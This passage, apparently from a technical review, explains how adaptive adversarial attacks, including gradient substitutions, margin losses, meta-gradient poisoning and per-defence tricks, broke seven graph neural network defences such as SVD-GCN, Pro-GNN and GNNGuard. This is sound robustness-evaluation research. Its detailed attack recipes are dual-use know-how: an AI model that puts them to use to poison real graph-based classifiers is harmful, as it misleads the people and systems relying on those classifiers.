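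The simplest approximation treats the purifier as returning its input unchanged. This is reasonable for an image purifier that makes only slight corrections, but it works badly for a filter that deletes edges, because the attacker would waste the budget on edges that the filter removes, as in a transfer attack.

The attacker can also change the purifier during the search, either by using a smoother version in both the forward and backward passes or by turning off a threshold altogether. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this effective because it provides a gradient for every possible edge, including those the defence would currently delete. They did this for several defences, for instance by replacing SVD-GCN's unstable decomposition with a simpler formula. Unlike with BPDA, the loss is computed on a modified defence, so the attack may appear to make steady progress while the real purifier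 removes everything it adds.

An attacker can restrict the search to edges that the filter would keep. If the filter depends only on node features, as Wu and colleagues' deletion rule does, the attacker can work out beforehand which node pairs it would delete and exclude them. Under that rule the gradient of a deleted edge is already correctly zero, but the restriction still helps attacks that don't use gradients, because they no longer have to test edges that cannot matter. If the filter's decisions depend on the rest of the graph, as GNNGuard's do, the attacker has to update the list of excluded pairs during the search.

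**Averaging over randomness.** If a purifier deletes edges at random or adds noise, a single gradient reflects one random outcome that the defence will probably not repeat. The remedy is to optimise the average loss over the purifier's random choices $r$, estimated from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_p\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(h(R_r(A \oplus p)))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_p\, \ell\big(h(R_{r_i}(A \oplus p))\big).$$

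If a purifier drops each edge with a probability of one half, an edge has a zero gradient in about half of the draws, but its average gradient over many draws reflects the edge's usual effect. Image researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation. It takes a lot of computation, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, $k$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. An attacker can combine BPDA with averaging when a purifier is both random and non-differentiable.

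For attacks on a single node, Mujkanovic and colleagues used a search that needs no gradients, which they call greedy brute force. It tries every flip that involves the target or one of its neighbours, runs the complete defence each time, and keeps the flip that does the most damage. It then repeats the search on the changed graph until the defence misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

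Greedy brute force needs only the defence's outputs, so it adapts to any purifier without modification. On Cora ML, attacking a node with four neighbours takes about 12,000 model runs per flip. A global attack with a 5% budget would have to try all 3.1 million pairs before each of its 253 flips, or nearly 800 million runs in total. For single nodes, brute force was most often the strongest attack in the experiments, although PGD and Nettack sometimes beat it.

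Nettack is also greedy but much faster, because it scores each flip with a formula instead of running the model. Zügner and colleagues obtained the formula by removing the non-linear function from a two-layer GCN, which reduces the class scores to $\hat A^2 X W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ is a single weight matrix. A flip's score is the target node's highest wrong-class score after the flip, minus its score for the original class. Each flip changes only a few entries of $\hat A^2$, and each entry takes constant time to update.

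Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted Nettack by skipping flips that the purifier would undo, or by lowering their scores. This made the attack much stronger against the defences it was adapted to. Giving Nettack the defended model's trained weights without these changes rarely helped, presumably because its scoring formula still described a GCN with no purifier.

The attacker uses all these substitutions only during the search. For the final test, the attacker has to run the original defence, with every threshold and random step in place, on the graph the search produced. The resulting accuracy is a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy, however crude the approximations were. The attacker can also use the original purifier earlier, to choose among the 100 graphs sampled at the end of PGD, because that choice doesn't require gradients.

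### Choosing what to maximise

A global attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes only when a node crosses from right to wrong, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker has to maximise a smoother loss instead. Let $z_c$ be the network's raw score, or logit, for class $c$, let $p_c$ be the corresponding probability, and let $c^*$ be the true class. The usual candidates for a single node are:

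| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_{c^*}$ |
| Logit margin | $m = \max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}$ |
| Probability margin | $\max_{c \ne c^*} p_c - p_{c^*}$ |
| Tanh margin | $\tanh(m)$ |

Both margins are negative when the node is classified correctly and positive when it is misclassified. Tanh is steep around zero and levels off towards −1 and +1.

Networks usually train with cross-entropy, and early attacks reused it. For a global attack it has a serious flaw. Take a problem with two classes and two nodes. Node U is already misclassified, with a logit margin of 2, and node V is barely correct, with a margin of −0.5. The attacker has one flip left, which can raise either node's margin by 1. Only a flip against V lowers accuracy. The losses increase by these amounts:

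| Loss | Flip against U (2 → 3) | Flip against V (−0.5 → 0.5) | Preferred target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.50 | U |
| Logit margin | 1.00 | 1.00 | No preference |
| Probability margin | 0.14 | 0.49 | V |
| Tanh margin | 0.03 | 0.92 | V |

An attacker who maximises mean cross-entropy uses the last flip on U and gains nothing, because U is already misclassified. The loss favours this flip because cross-entropy keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The mean logit margin treats all nodes alike, so it would also favour U if that flip had a slightly larger effect. The other two losses level off for nodes that are clearly wrong, so the attacker uses the budget on nodes near the decision boundary.

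Geisler and colleagues saw this in real attacks. The cross-entropy sometimes rose steadily while accuracy barely changed, because most of the attacked nodes were already misclassified. The problem was worst when the budget was small compared with the number of nodes.

It might seem better to ignore misclassified nodes altogether. Masked cross-entropy does this by averaging only over nodes that are still correct. It works well with a greedy attack but not with PGD, as their results for a GCN on Cora ML with 10% of edges changed show:

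| Loss | Accuracy after greedy gradient attack | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Logit margin | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

They traced the difference to PGD's projection. Once a node is misclassified, a masked loss gives its edges no further gradient, but each projection still subtracts $\mu$ from their values. After a few rounds the edges are too weak to keep the node misclassified, so its prediction swings back and forth. A greedy attack doesn't have this problem, because a flipped edge stays flipped. The tanh margin avoids it by still rewarding the attacker slightly for pushing a misclassified node further past the decision boundary, so that the node ends up at a safe distance from it.

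Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the tanh and probability margins worked better in almost all of their global attacks. Attacks on a single node can use the plain logit margin, because the budget isn't split among several nodes.

### Attacking the training process

In a poisoning attack, the defence trains on the altered graph, so each flip changes both the graph on which the model makes predictions and the parameters it learns. An attacker can ignore the effect on the parameters, compute an evasion attack on a model trained on the clean graph, and hope that the perturbation still works after retraining. This takes little computation, but the attack is usually weaker than one that takes the training into account.

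Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced such an attack, Metattack. It treats training as one long computation. Starting from the parameters $\theta_0$, each training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A', X),\, y\big).$$

Every step depends on the graph $A'$, and so do the final parameters $\theta_T$. The attacker records all the steps, which is known as unrolling the training, and differentiates through them back to the start:

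$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA'} = \frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A'} + \frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA'}.$$

The resulting meta-gradient estimates how changing the graph would affect the loss after training. The term $\partial\ell_{\text{attack}}/\partial A'$ covers the effect on predictions when the model's parameters are held fixed, and the rest covers the effect on the parameters learned in training.

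Accounting for the effect on learning was essential. Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the edges in the 7,981-edge version of Cora ML. An undefended GCN trained on the clean graph misclassified 16.6% of the unlabelled nodes. An attack that ignored the effect on learning raised the error rate only to 17.2%, whereas one that used the full meta-gradient raised it to 24.5%.

In another experiment, they altered 25% of the edges and tested the parameters learned from each graph on the other graph. A GCN with parameters learned from the clean graph was still 83% accurate on the poisoned graph, down from 85%. With parameters learned from the poisoned graph, it classified only about half of the nodes correctly even on the clean graph, so most of the damage was in the learned parameters.

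A poisoning attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes. Metattack's strongest version trains a model on the known labels, uses its predictions as stand-in labels for the other nodes, and maximises the loss on those nodes. Supplying the true labels instead did not make the attack stronger on this graph.

Metattack makes one change at a time. It computes the meta-gradient, flips the pair with the most promising value, trains again from scratch, and repeats these steps until it has used up the budget. A 5% budget on this graph means 399 flips, each with its own training run of 100 steps.

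The original attack unrolls the training of a simplified GCN. An adaptive version must unroll the defence's training instead. If the purifier runs before training, the gradient must also pass back through it, which may require the substitutions described above. If the defence learns the graph along with the parameters, as Pro-GNN does, the unrolled steps include all the updates to the edges.

Choosing flips greedily can backfire, because the best first flip may not be part of the best combination. Suppose an attacker can make two flips. Flip *a* alone raises the loss by 3, and flips *b* and *c* raise it by 2 each. Together, *b* and *c* raise it by 6, perhaps because they get a neighbourhood past a filter that stops either one alone. Combining *a* with *b* or *c* raises it by only 4. A greedy attacker chooses *a* first, and so raises the loss by 4 instead of 6.

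Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore combined meta-gradients with PGD to make Meta-PGD. This attack gives every pair a fractional value, trains the model on the fractional graph, updates all the values with the meta-gradient, and then projects them onto the budget. In the example, flip a might have the highest value at first, but its value can fall as b and c gain weight, because the attack doesn't choose any flips until the final sampling. It may still miss the best solution, since gradient steps can also get stuck. In their experiments, Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case.

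The success of a poisoning attack also depends on the seed, the number that sets the model's random starting parameters. A perturbation that works for one seed may fail for another. This was a particular problem when Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred evasion attacks on Pro-GNN to poisoning. They solved it by training several auxiliary models on the clean graph, each with a different seed, and picking one at random for each PGD step. A flip then keeps a high value only if it harms most of these models, so it is more likely to harm the retrained model too.

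### The order of work

Mujkanovic and colleagues arranged these techniques into a six-step method:

1. **Understand how the defence works.** A filter that runs before training needs a different attack from a defence that adds terms to the training loss.
2. **Look for obvious weaknesses.** The attacker transfers perturbations from related models and tries a gradient-free search. The team published its own perturbed graphs for this purpose.
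3. **Run a gradient attack on the defence itself.** It makes sense to start with FGA and move on to PGD. For poisoning, the team recommends meta-gradients, which almost always beat transferred evasion attacks.
4. **Repair the gradients.** The attacker replaces, relaxes or removes the parts of the defence that block them, and restores these parts for the final test.
5. **Adjust the loss.** A higher loss should mean a more successful attack, which is often untrue of cross-entropy.
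6. **Tune the attack's settings.** These include the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimiser.

An attacker goes back and forth between the steps, because it is rarely clear why an attack failed. A wrong learning rate and a blocked gradient can both leave accuracy unchanged. The settings can matter as much as the design. Metattack, for example, became weaker when the unrolled training used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and stronger when it used plain gradient descent.

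Several of the team's practical lessons concern numerical stability. Defences often divide by quantities that can be close to zero, such as the total similarity between a node and its neighbours. The slope of $1/x$ has a magnitude of a trillion at $x = 10^{-6}$, but only 10,000 at $x = 10^{-2}$. Clamping these quantities to a minimum value prevents a few enormous values from dominating the gradient. For GNNGuard, the team raised this minimum from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ during the attack.

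Gradient clipping serves a similar purpose. If the whole gradient is longer than a set limit, the attacker shrinks it to that length without changing its direction. The team used a limit of 1 for Meta-PGD on an undefended GCN.

Randomness during training can require a fixed random seed, the opposite of the treatment for a random purifier. GRAND, a defence that randomly blanks out node features during training, made the meta-gradients very noisy. The attack therefore used the same seed in every round, so that the loss changed only when the graph did. Averaging over many training runs would have taken far more computation. A fixed seed may produce a perturbation that works only for that seed, so the final test should use others.

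The starting point can also decide whether an attack succeeds. PGD often starts with every value at zero, but Meta-PGD sometimes made no progress from there. The fix was to start from a graph that another attack had already perturbed. For GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, a graph perturbed to attack Pro-GNN was a good enough starting point, unlike one perturbed to attack an undefended GCN.

Finally, an attacker can leave out parts of a defence that slow down the search and contribute little to robustness. Pro-GNN's training includes a computationally heavy term that pushes the graph towards a few simple patterns. The team dropped this term when training auxiliary models and computing meta-gradients, and the attack remained just as strong.

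Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to build a first working attack on Wu and colleagues' deletion rule, and three days to build one on SVD-GCN. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it, and that their method reduces the effort needed. Some developers have since used the method on their own work. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), for instance, proposes a new way of combining neighbours and tests it with an adaptive PGD attack that largely follows theirs.

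## How were particular graph defences broken?

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defences. To avoid cherry-picking, they chose the defences before running any experiments. Five are purifiers in the broad sense: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. The other two, RGCN and GRAND, do not change the edges and are useful for comparison.

### Jaccard-GCN

A GCN that uses Wu and colleagues' deletion rule is usually called Jaccard-GCN. The rule deletes an edge if the Jaccard score of its two papers is no higher than a threshold $\varepsilon$. The score measures how many words the papers share. Wu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to zero, so the defence keeps any edge whose two papers share at least one word.

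They had some reason to expect the rule to work against attacks in general. They ran four different attacks against 40 chosen papers in each of two citation networks. After each attack, the undefended GCN classified at most 5% of these papers correctly, while the GCN with the deletion rule classified between 60% and 82.5% correctly. They concluded that all the attacks looked for similar edges and that the defence was "attack-independent". But all four attacks were designed against a GCN without the rule, so it isn't surprising that they chose similar edges.

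Jin and colleagues' result with Metattack on a second dataset was even more striking. As the share of changed edges rose from 0% to 25%, the undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 44.3%, while Jaccard-GCN's fell only from 74.8% to 72.5%.

The attacker's gradient shows why half an hour was enough to break the defence. Write $M_{ij} = 1$ for pairs of nodes with a score above $\varepsilon$ and $M_{ij} = 0$ for all others. The GCN receives $M \circ A'$, where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, so the attacker's gradient is

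$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A'_{ij}} = M_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial (M \circ A')_{ij}}.$$

The gradient is zero for any pair of nodes that the rule would delete, and for every other pair it is the ordinary gradient of the GCN on the filtered graph. PGD never increases the value of a pair whose gradient is always zero, so the whole budget goes to edges that survive the filter.

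A defender could raise $\varepsilon$ to rule out more of the attacker's options, but this would also delete more real citations, since papers on the same topic often have few words in common. In Wu and colleagues' example, the genuine link that Nettack removed scored only 0.113. The rule also works only on features that can be compared word by word. For numerical features, Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version that uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An adaptive attack got past that version too, on the network of about 169,000 papers.

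### SVD-GCN: the rule and the argument for it

SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with its closest approximation of rank $r$, a number that the defender chooses:

$$A_r = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each term is one pattern of connections, and its singular value $\sigma_k$ measures the pattern's strength. Because $A$ is symmetric, the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the same eigenvector of $A$ up to sign, and the strongest patterns have the eigenvalues largest in absolute value. The GCN then trains on $A_r$, whose entries are fractions instead of zeros and ones.

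Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, reasoned that Nettack changes the links of only a few nodes, so its traces should be weak compared with the regular structure of the graph. More formally, Nettack makes $d + 2$ changes to a target with $d$ neighbours in their experiments, and these changes form a matrix $\delta A$ whose largest singular value is $\sqrt{d+2}$. If that is below $\sigma_r$, the smallest singular value that the defence keeps, the low-rank approximation should discard the changes. At rank $r = 10$, they estimated that only 0.13% of nodes in Citeseer and 0.19% in Cora ML have a degree of $\sigma_{10}^2$ or more, so almost every node seemed safe.

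The results against Nettack were good. On Citeseer, the undefended GCN classified 2% of the attacked nodes correctly, and SVD-GCN 64%.

However, the argument has a gap because it compares the strength of $\delta A$ with the strength of patterns in $A$, while the defence decomposes the sum $A + \delta A$. If the false edges are far from any strong pattern, the sum contains the old and new patterns separately, and the defence discards the weak new ones. But if a false edge touches a node that already dominates a strong pattern, the edge can become part of that pattern and survive. Such nodes are easy to find because nodes with many neighbours often dominate low-rank approximations, as *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) points out.

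Entezari and colleagues did consider an attack on the strong patterns, their own LowBlow, which uses fractional edges. It lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 64% to 31%. They were not too worried, because LowBlow noticeably alters the distribution of links per node. When they allowed only edge changes that preserve this distribution, the changes again appeared mainly in the weak patterns, and they concluded that SVD-GCN can filter out any attack that goes unnoticed.

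### How the attack on SVD-GCN works

Mujkanovic and colleagues spent three days building an attack that had to avoid the decomposition's unstable gradients. An eigenvector's derivative involves dividing by the gaps between eigenvalues, so it becomes huge when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. The team needed a simpler formula to predict which new edges would survive.

They found one by treating the graph geometrically. Each row of $A$ gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per node. Adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ moves point $i$ by one unit along axis $j$, and point $j$ by one unit along axis $i$. The defence projects all the points onto the subspace spanned by the $r$ strongest eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$. The matrix for this projection is

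$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top .$$

Let $e_j$ be a step of length one along axis $j$. The projection turns it into $P e_j$, and the part that still points along axis $j$ is

$$e_j^\top P\, e_j = P_{jj}.$$

This number lies between 0 and 1. If it is close to 1, the defence preserves almost the whole step, and if it is close to 0, the defence removes nearly all of it. Since an edge moves two points along two different axes, the attacker averages the two scores:

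$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

The numbers $P_{jj}$ always add up to $r$. With $r = 50$ and the 2,485 nodes of Cora ML, for example, their average is 0.02, so most new edges should lose nearly all their weight. But the strongest eigenvectors of such graphs usually have a few large entries and many small ones, so a few nodes have a much higher $P_{jj}$, which makes them the weak points of the defence.

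The attacker now splits the altered graph into the original $A$ and the changes $\delta A$. The low-rank approximation of the original, $\text{LRA}(A)$, needs to be computed only once. The attacker then replaces the defence with

$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta A$, so its gradient is stable and easy to compute. For each pair of nodes, this gradient is the GCN's gradient multiplied by the pair's weight $W_{ij}$. The attack therefore no longer favours changes that would do a lot of damage to a GCN but have a low weight.

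Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same weights in their other attacks. They added $\log W_{ij}$ to Nettack's score for each flip, which heavily penalises edges that the defence would filter out. Their brute-force search skipped pairs with a weight below 0.2 and tried the rest in descending order of weight.

### A worked example

A small graph shows how well this approximation works. Node $c$ is a hub linked to four leaves, which have no other links. Nodes $x$ and $y$ are linked only to each other, as are $u$ and $v$. The defence keeps two patterns, so $r = 2$.

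The hub and its leaves produce two singular values of 2, and each pair produces two singular values of 1. The defence therefore keeps the star around $c$ unchanged and deletes the edges $x$–$y$ and $u$–$v$, so node $x$ loses its only neighbour even when nobody has attacked the graph.

The two eigenvectors that the defence keeps both have an entry of $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the hub. For each leaf, the entry is $1/(2\sqrt{2})$ in one and $-1/(2\sqrt{2})$ in the other. All the remaining entries are zero. Squaring and adding gives

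$$P_{cc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1, \qquad P_{\text{leaf}} = \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac14, \qquad P_{xx} = P_{yy} = P_{uu} = P_{vv} = 0 .$$

As expected, the scores add up to 2. Now suppose the attacker wants to change the label of $x$ and may add one edge. A link from $x$ to the hub has weight $W = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. A link to a leaf has weight $(0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125$, and a link to $u$ has weight 0. The table compares these predictions with what happens if the defence recomputes the whole decomposition after the attack:

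| False edge | Predicted weight $W$ | Exact weight of false edge | Exact weight of genuine edge $x$–$y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 |
| $x$–hub | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| $x$–leaf | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| $x$–$u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions put the three edges in the right order but underestimate how much of the first two survives, because the approximation holds the patterns fixed, while in the exact calculation the new edge changes them. Once $x$ is linked to the hub, it is in effect a fifth leaf, and the strongest pattern expands to include it. A single edge changes the patterns a lot in a graph this small, but on the real citation networks, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the directions of the strongest eigenvectors stayed roughly the same during the attack.

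The attacker mainly needs the estimated weights to rank the edges correctly, because the search only has to find the best edges and the final test uses the real decomposition. An inaccurate weight can still weaken the attack somewhat. With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, the brute-force search would skip the link from $x$ to a leaf, even though half of the link's weight would survive the decomposition.

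The example also shows where the original argument for SVD-GCN fails. A single added edge has a singular value of 1, and the smallest singular value the defence keeps is 2, so by that argument, the defence should discard any such edge. It does discard the link to $u$, but not the other two. The link to the hub comes out stronger than it went in, with more than four times the weight of $x$'s only genuine link.

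The reconstruction also contains links that were not in the original graph and that the attacker did not add. After the attacker joins $x$ to the hub, the purified graph connects $y$ to each of the four leaves with a weight of 0.22. *GARNET* (2022), which proposes a different low-rank purifier, criticises SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN on similar grounds. It argues that such methods turn a sparse graph into a dense one, which makes them impractical for large networks, and that they keep so few patterns that they may lose important parts of the clean graph.

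### Pro-GNN

Instead of cleaning the graph once, Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the classifier. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) derives the method from three properties of real graphs: most nodes have few neighbours, a few strong patterns explain most connections, and neighbours have similar features. Its developers checked these properties by running Metattack. They found that it increased the rank of the matrix, which is the number of patterns needed to reproduce it exactly, and often joined nodes with very different features. The defence minimises

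$$\|A' - S\|_F^2 + \alpha \|S\|_1 + \beta \|S\|_* + \lambda\,\text{tr}(X^\top \hat L X) + \gamma\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S, X), y\big)$$

over both $S$ and the classifier's parameters $\theta$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term:

- The first term adds up the squared differences between $S$ and the graph that the defender received, so the new graph cannot drift too far from it.
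- $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of all edge weights. Penalising it removes weak edges.
- $\|S\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it favours graphs made of a few strong patterns.
- The fourth term, in which $\hat L$ is the normalised Laplacian matrix of $S$, measures how much features differ between neighbours. It equals $\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \|x_i/\sqrt{d_i} - x_j/\sqrt{d_j}\|^2$, where $x_i$ is the feature list of node $i$ and $d_i$ its degree, so an edge between dissimilar nodes is costly.
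- The last term is the classifier's ordinary training loss.

Two of these terms, $\|S\|_1$ and $\|S\|_*$, are not differentiable, so each update of $S$ starts with a gradient step on only the other terms. The defence then subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value of $S$ and replaces negative results with zero. It does the same to every edge weight, then clips all weights to between 0 and 1.

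This is gentler than SVD-GCN, which either keeps a singular value unchanged or removes it. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 from every singular value of the clean graph would give the links around the hub a weight of 0.75 and the link $x$–$y$ a weight of 0.5, whereas SVD-GCN gives them weights of 1 and 0 respectively.

Pro-GNN did well against Metattack, the attack that informed its design. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* reports an accuracy of 69.7% on Cora with 25% of the edges changed, compared with 47.5% for an undefended GCN. Without Pro-GNN's feature term, accuracy was 56.5%, so more than half of the gain at this budget depended on Jaccard-GCN's assumption that false edges join dissimilar nodes.

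Mujkanovic and colleagues had found an elegant formula for attacking SVD-GCN, but they could not find one for this defence and describe the work as engineering and tinkering. Their first poisoning attack reused a graph from an evasion attack, and it worked only if the new training run had the same random seed as the model they had attacked.

The most likely reason is that Pro-GNN's two learning processes influence each other. The random starting parameters affect the classifier's loss, the loss affects which edges the defence weakens, and the weakened graph affects the next parameters. Different seeds can therefore produce different purified graphs, so a false edge may survive with one seed but not another. Knowing the seed also helped attacks on an ordinary GCN, but it helped much more against Pro-GNN, especially after the team tuned the defence's settings to make it more robust.

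The first attack's success depended on the random seed, and a defender can't count on a lucky one. Searching with several auxiliary models, each trained with a different seed, removed most of this dependence. Someone who tested Pro-GNN with the first attack alone might have concluded that the defence was robust to poisoning.

The team also had to leave the nuclear norm out of the search because it is slow to compute and has no usable meta-gradient. They had to restart PGD from random points when it got stuck at a low attack loss, and to start Meta-PGD from a graph perturbed to attack a GCN.

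According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the attack succeeded only with all of these changes together, so a developer who tried just one or two could easily have given up too early. Omitting the nuclear norm from the search did not weaken the attack on the full defence. This suggests that the penalty did little to stop an informed attacker, even though a low-rank graph was central to Pro-GNN's design.

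### GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) criticised SVD-GCN for being designed specifically for Nettack. It tested its own defence with Nettack and Metattack. On Cora, an undefended GCN under Nettack classified 25% of 40 target nodes correctly, and GNNGuard raised this to 70.5%. In one example from a larger citation network, Nettack linked a paper about internet technology to four papers on artificial intelligence. The undefended model then classified the paper as artificial intelligence, and adding GNNGuard restored the correct classification.

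The defence relies on homophily. At every layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current descriptions of two neighbours and drops the edge if the similarity is below 0.1. It then rescales the similarities around each node to add up to 1, takes their exponentials, and blends the resulting weights with those of the previous layer. Zhang and Zitnik also describe a learned rule for dropping edges, but it is switched off in their published code, so Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked the defence without it.

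The exponential gives surviving edges rather similar weights. Suppose a node has three neighbours with a similarity of 0.5 and a fourth with a similarity of 0.1, just enough to pass the threshold. Rescaling changes these values to 0.31 and 0.06, and the exponential turns them into weights of 1.37 and 1.06. The suspicious neighbour is one-fifth as similar as the others but has only 22% less weight at this stage. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the threshold, and an attacker whose edges pass it loses little influence.

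The threshold also hides the gradient for edges that currently fail it, so Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation to give these edges a gradient. The attack needed nothing else new except the limit on small divisors. Zhang and Zitnik had themselves warned that someone could use GNNGuard to study how GNNs work and then improve existing attacks.

Soft-Median-GDC, the defence of Geisler and colleagues, does not look for suspicious edges before averaging. It first replaces the graph with the results of random walks. Each walk starts at a node and returns there with a probability of 15% at every step, and the new weight of another node depends on how often the walk visits it. The defence keeps the 64 largest weights for each node and sets the rest to zero. When it combines the remaining neighbours, it gives neighbour $j$ a weight proportional to

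$$a_{ij}\, e^{-c_j/\tau},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight from the random walks, $c_j$ is the distance between $j$'s description and the median of the neighbourhood, and $\tau$ controls how strictly the defence treats outliers. The idea is that a few false neighbours with extreme features can shift an average a long way, but they hardly move a median.

Geisler and colleagues made this calculation differentiable so that it would work in training and be open to gradient attacks. But two steps still hide information from the attacker. A node outside the 64 largest weights has no influence, and the defence computes $c_j$ only for existing neighbours. During the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues removed the limit of 64 and measured the distance from each median to every node in the graph. This gave them a gradient for each edge they could add.

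### RGCN and GRAND

RGCN describes each node with a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers and reduces the influence of features with high variance. The idea is that an attack will show up as uncertainty. But every step is differentiable, so an ordinary gradient attack on the defence was strong enough to break it. For poisoning, the team only had to increase one small constant to keep the calculation stable.

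GRAND spreads node features along the edges, then trains an MLP on the result. During training, it blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes and trains the network to make consistent predictions across several such versions. This makes the network less dependent on any one neighbour, but GRAND does not remove false edges. In their attack, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the fixed seed and the starting point borrowed from the attack on Pro-GNN. They also used one random version per round instead of several, which saved memory.

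GRAND was thus harder to attack than Jaccard-GCN, although it is not a purifier. How hard an attack is to build depends on how smooth and predictable the defence's training is, and is a poor guide to how many harmful edges the defence lets through. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave times only for Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN. They noted that some defences needed adjustments that took time to develop but could then be reused to break other difficult defences quickly.

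To check whether the adjustments helped, they also ran the attacks without them, and these attacks were weaker. The adjustments included skipping deleted edges for Jaccard-GCN, the weights $W$ for SVD-GCN, the auxiliary models for Pro-GNN, and the special starting points for GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC.

### What the successful edges looked like

The team examined the edges in their strongest attacks at each budget. Against all seven defences, and against the undefended GCN, most changes were additions. But the defences differed in which additions worked and in how useful deletions were:

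| Defence | Edge changes that stood out in the strongest attacks |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Added links between papers with at least some words in common |
| SVD-GCN | Added links to nodes with very many neighbours, near the centre of the graph |
| GNNGuard | Added links between nodes with very similar features; many deletions |
| GRAND | Added links between very dissimilar nodes; many deletions |
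| Soft-Median-GDC | Many deletions; in attacks on single nodes, added links between similar nodes |

For SVD-GCN, the pattern matches the worked example. In most other global attacks, the changed edges joined nodes with fewer neighbours than average.

A plausible explanation for the deletions in GNNGuard's case is that it can weaken or drop an edge but can't restore a missing one. A deletion therefore always takes full effect, while a false edge has to pass the similarity test at every layer. Removing a genuine neighbour also gives the remaining neighbours more influence, including any false ones.

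Attackers have another reason to delete edges when the defence uses a median. When a GNN takes an average, one added neighbour with extreme features can outweigh several ordinary ones, so an addition usually does more damage than a deletion. A median limits the effect of extreme values and depends mostly on which side has the majority. If a node has three genuine neighbours, removing one brings the attacker as close to a majority as adding a false one. The real defence also mixes in distant nodes and uses a softened median, but the same tendency probably remains. Deletions were much more common in attacks on single nodes than in global attacks.

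In attacks on Soft-Median-GDC, the similarity of false neighbours to existing ones matters mainly when the target is a single node. The defence treats a false neighbour that is too different as an outlier, and the neighbour loses its influence. A global attack changes so many edges that the median may move, in which case the new neighbours no longer look unusual.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also measured how often a changed edge joined two nodes of the same class. The share was the same in attacks on Jaccard-GCN as in attacks on an undefended GCN. The attacker could pass the word test and still choose neighbours from the wrong class as freely as without the defence, so the researchers concluded that the Jaccard score is a poor way to detect edges between classes.

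The share was higher for SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. The team took this as a hint that these defences filter out some edges between classes and force the attacker to use others. This is reasonable, but the share counts deleted edges as well as added ones. Most genuine edges join nodes of the same class, so an attack with many deletions will have a higher share regardless of which edges it adds. The hint is therefore less convincing for GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC, where deletions were most common.

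The team compared the singular values of Cora ML and Citeseer before and after global attacks that changed 7.5% of the edges. Attacks on SVD-GCN altered the strong patterns more, and the weak patterns less, than attacks on an undefended GCN. But some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the strong patterns. The changes to weak patterns that Entezari and colleagues had observed were therefore typical of Nettack, not of successful attacks in general.

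This doesn't fully refute their claim that attacks on the strong patterns are noticeable, because Mujkanovic and colleagues did not require their altered graphs to preserve the distribution of links per node. A defender with a copy of the clean graph could see that the strong patterns had changed, but would not need a purifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could detect the change without a clean copy, or without at least knowing what singular values to expect.

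## How much measured robustness disappears when the attack is adapted?

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness of graph defences by 40% on average. This figure depends on how they scored robustness and which non-adaptive attacks they used for comparison.

### Setting up the comparison

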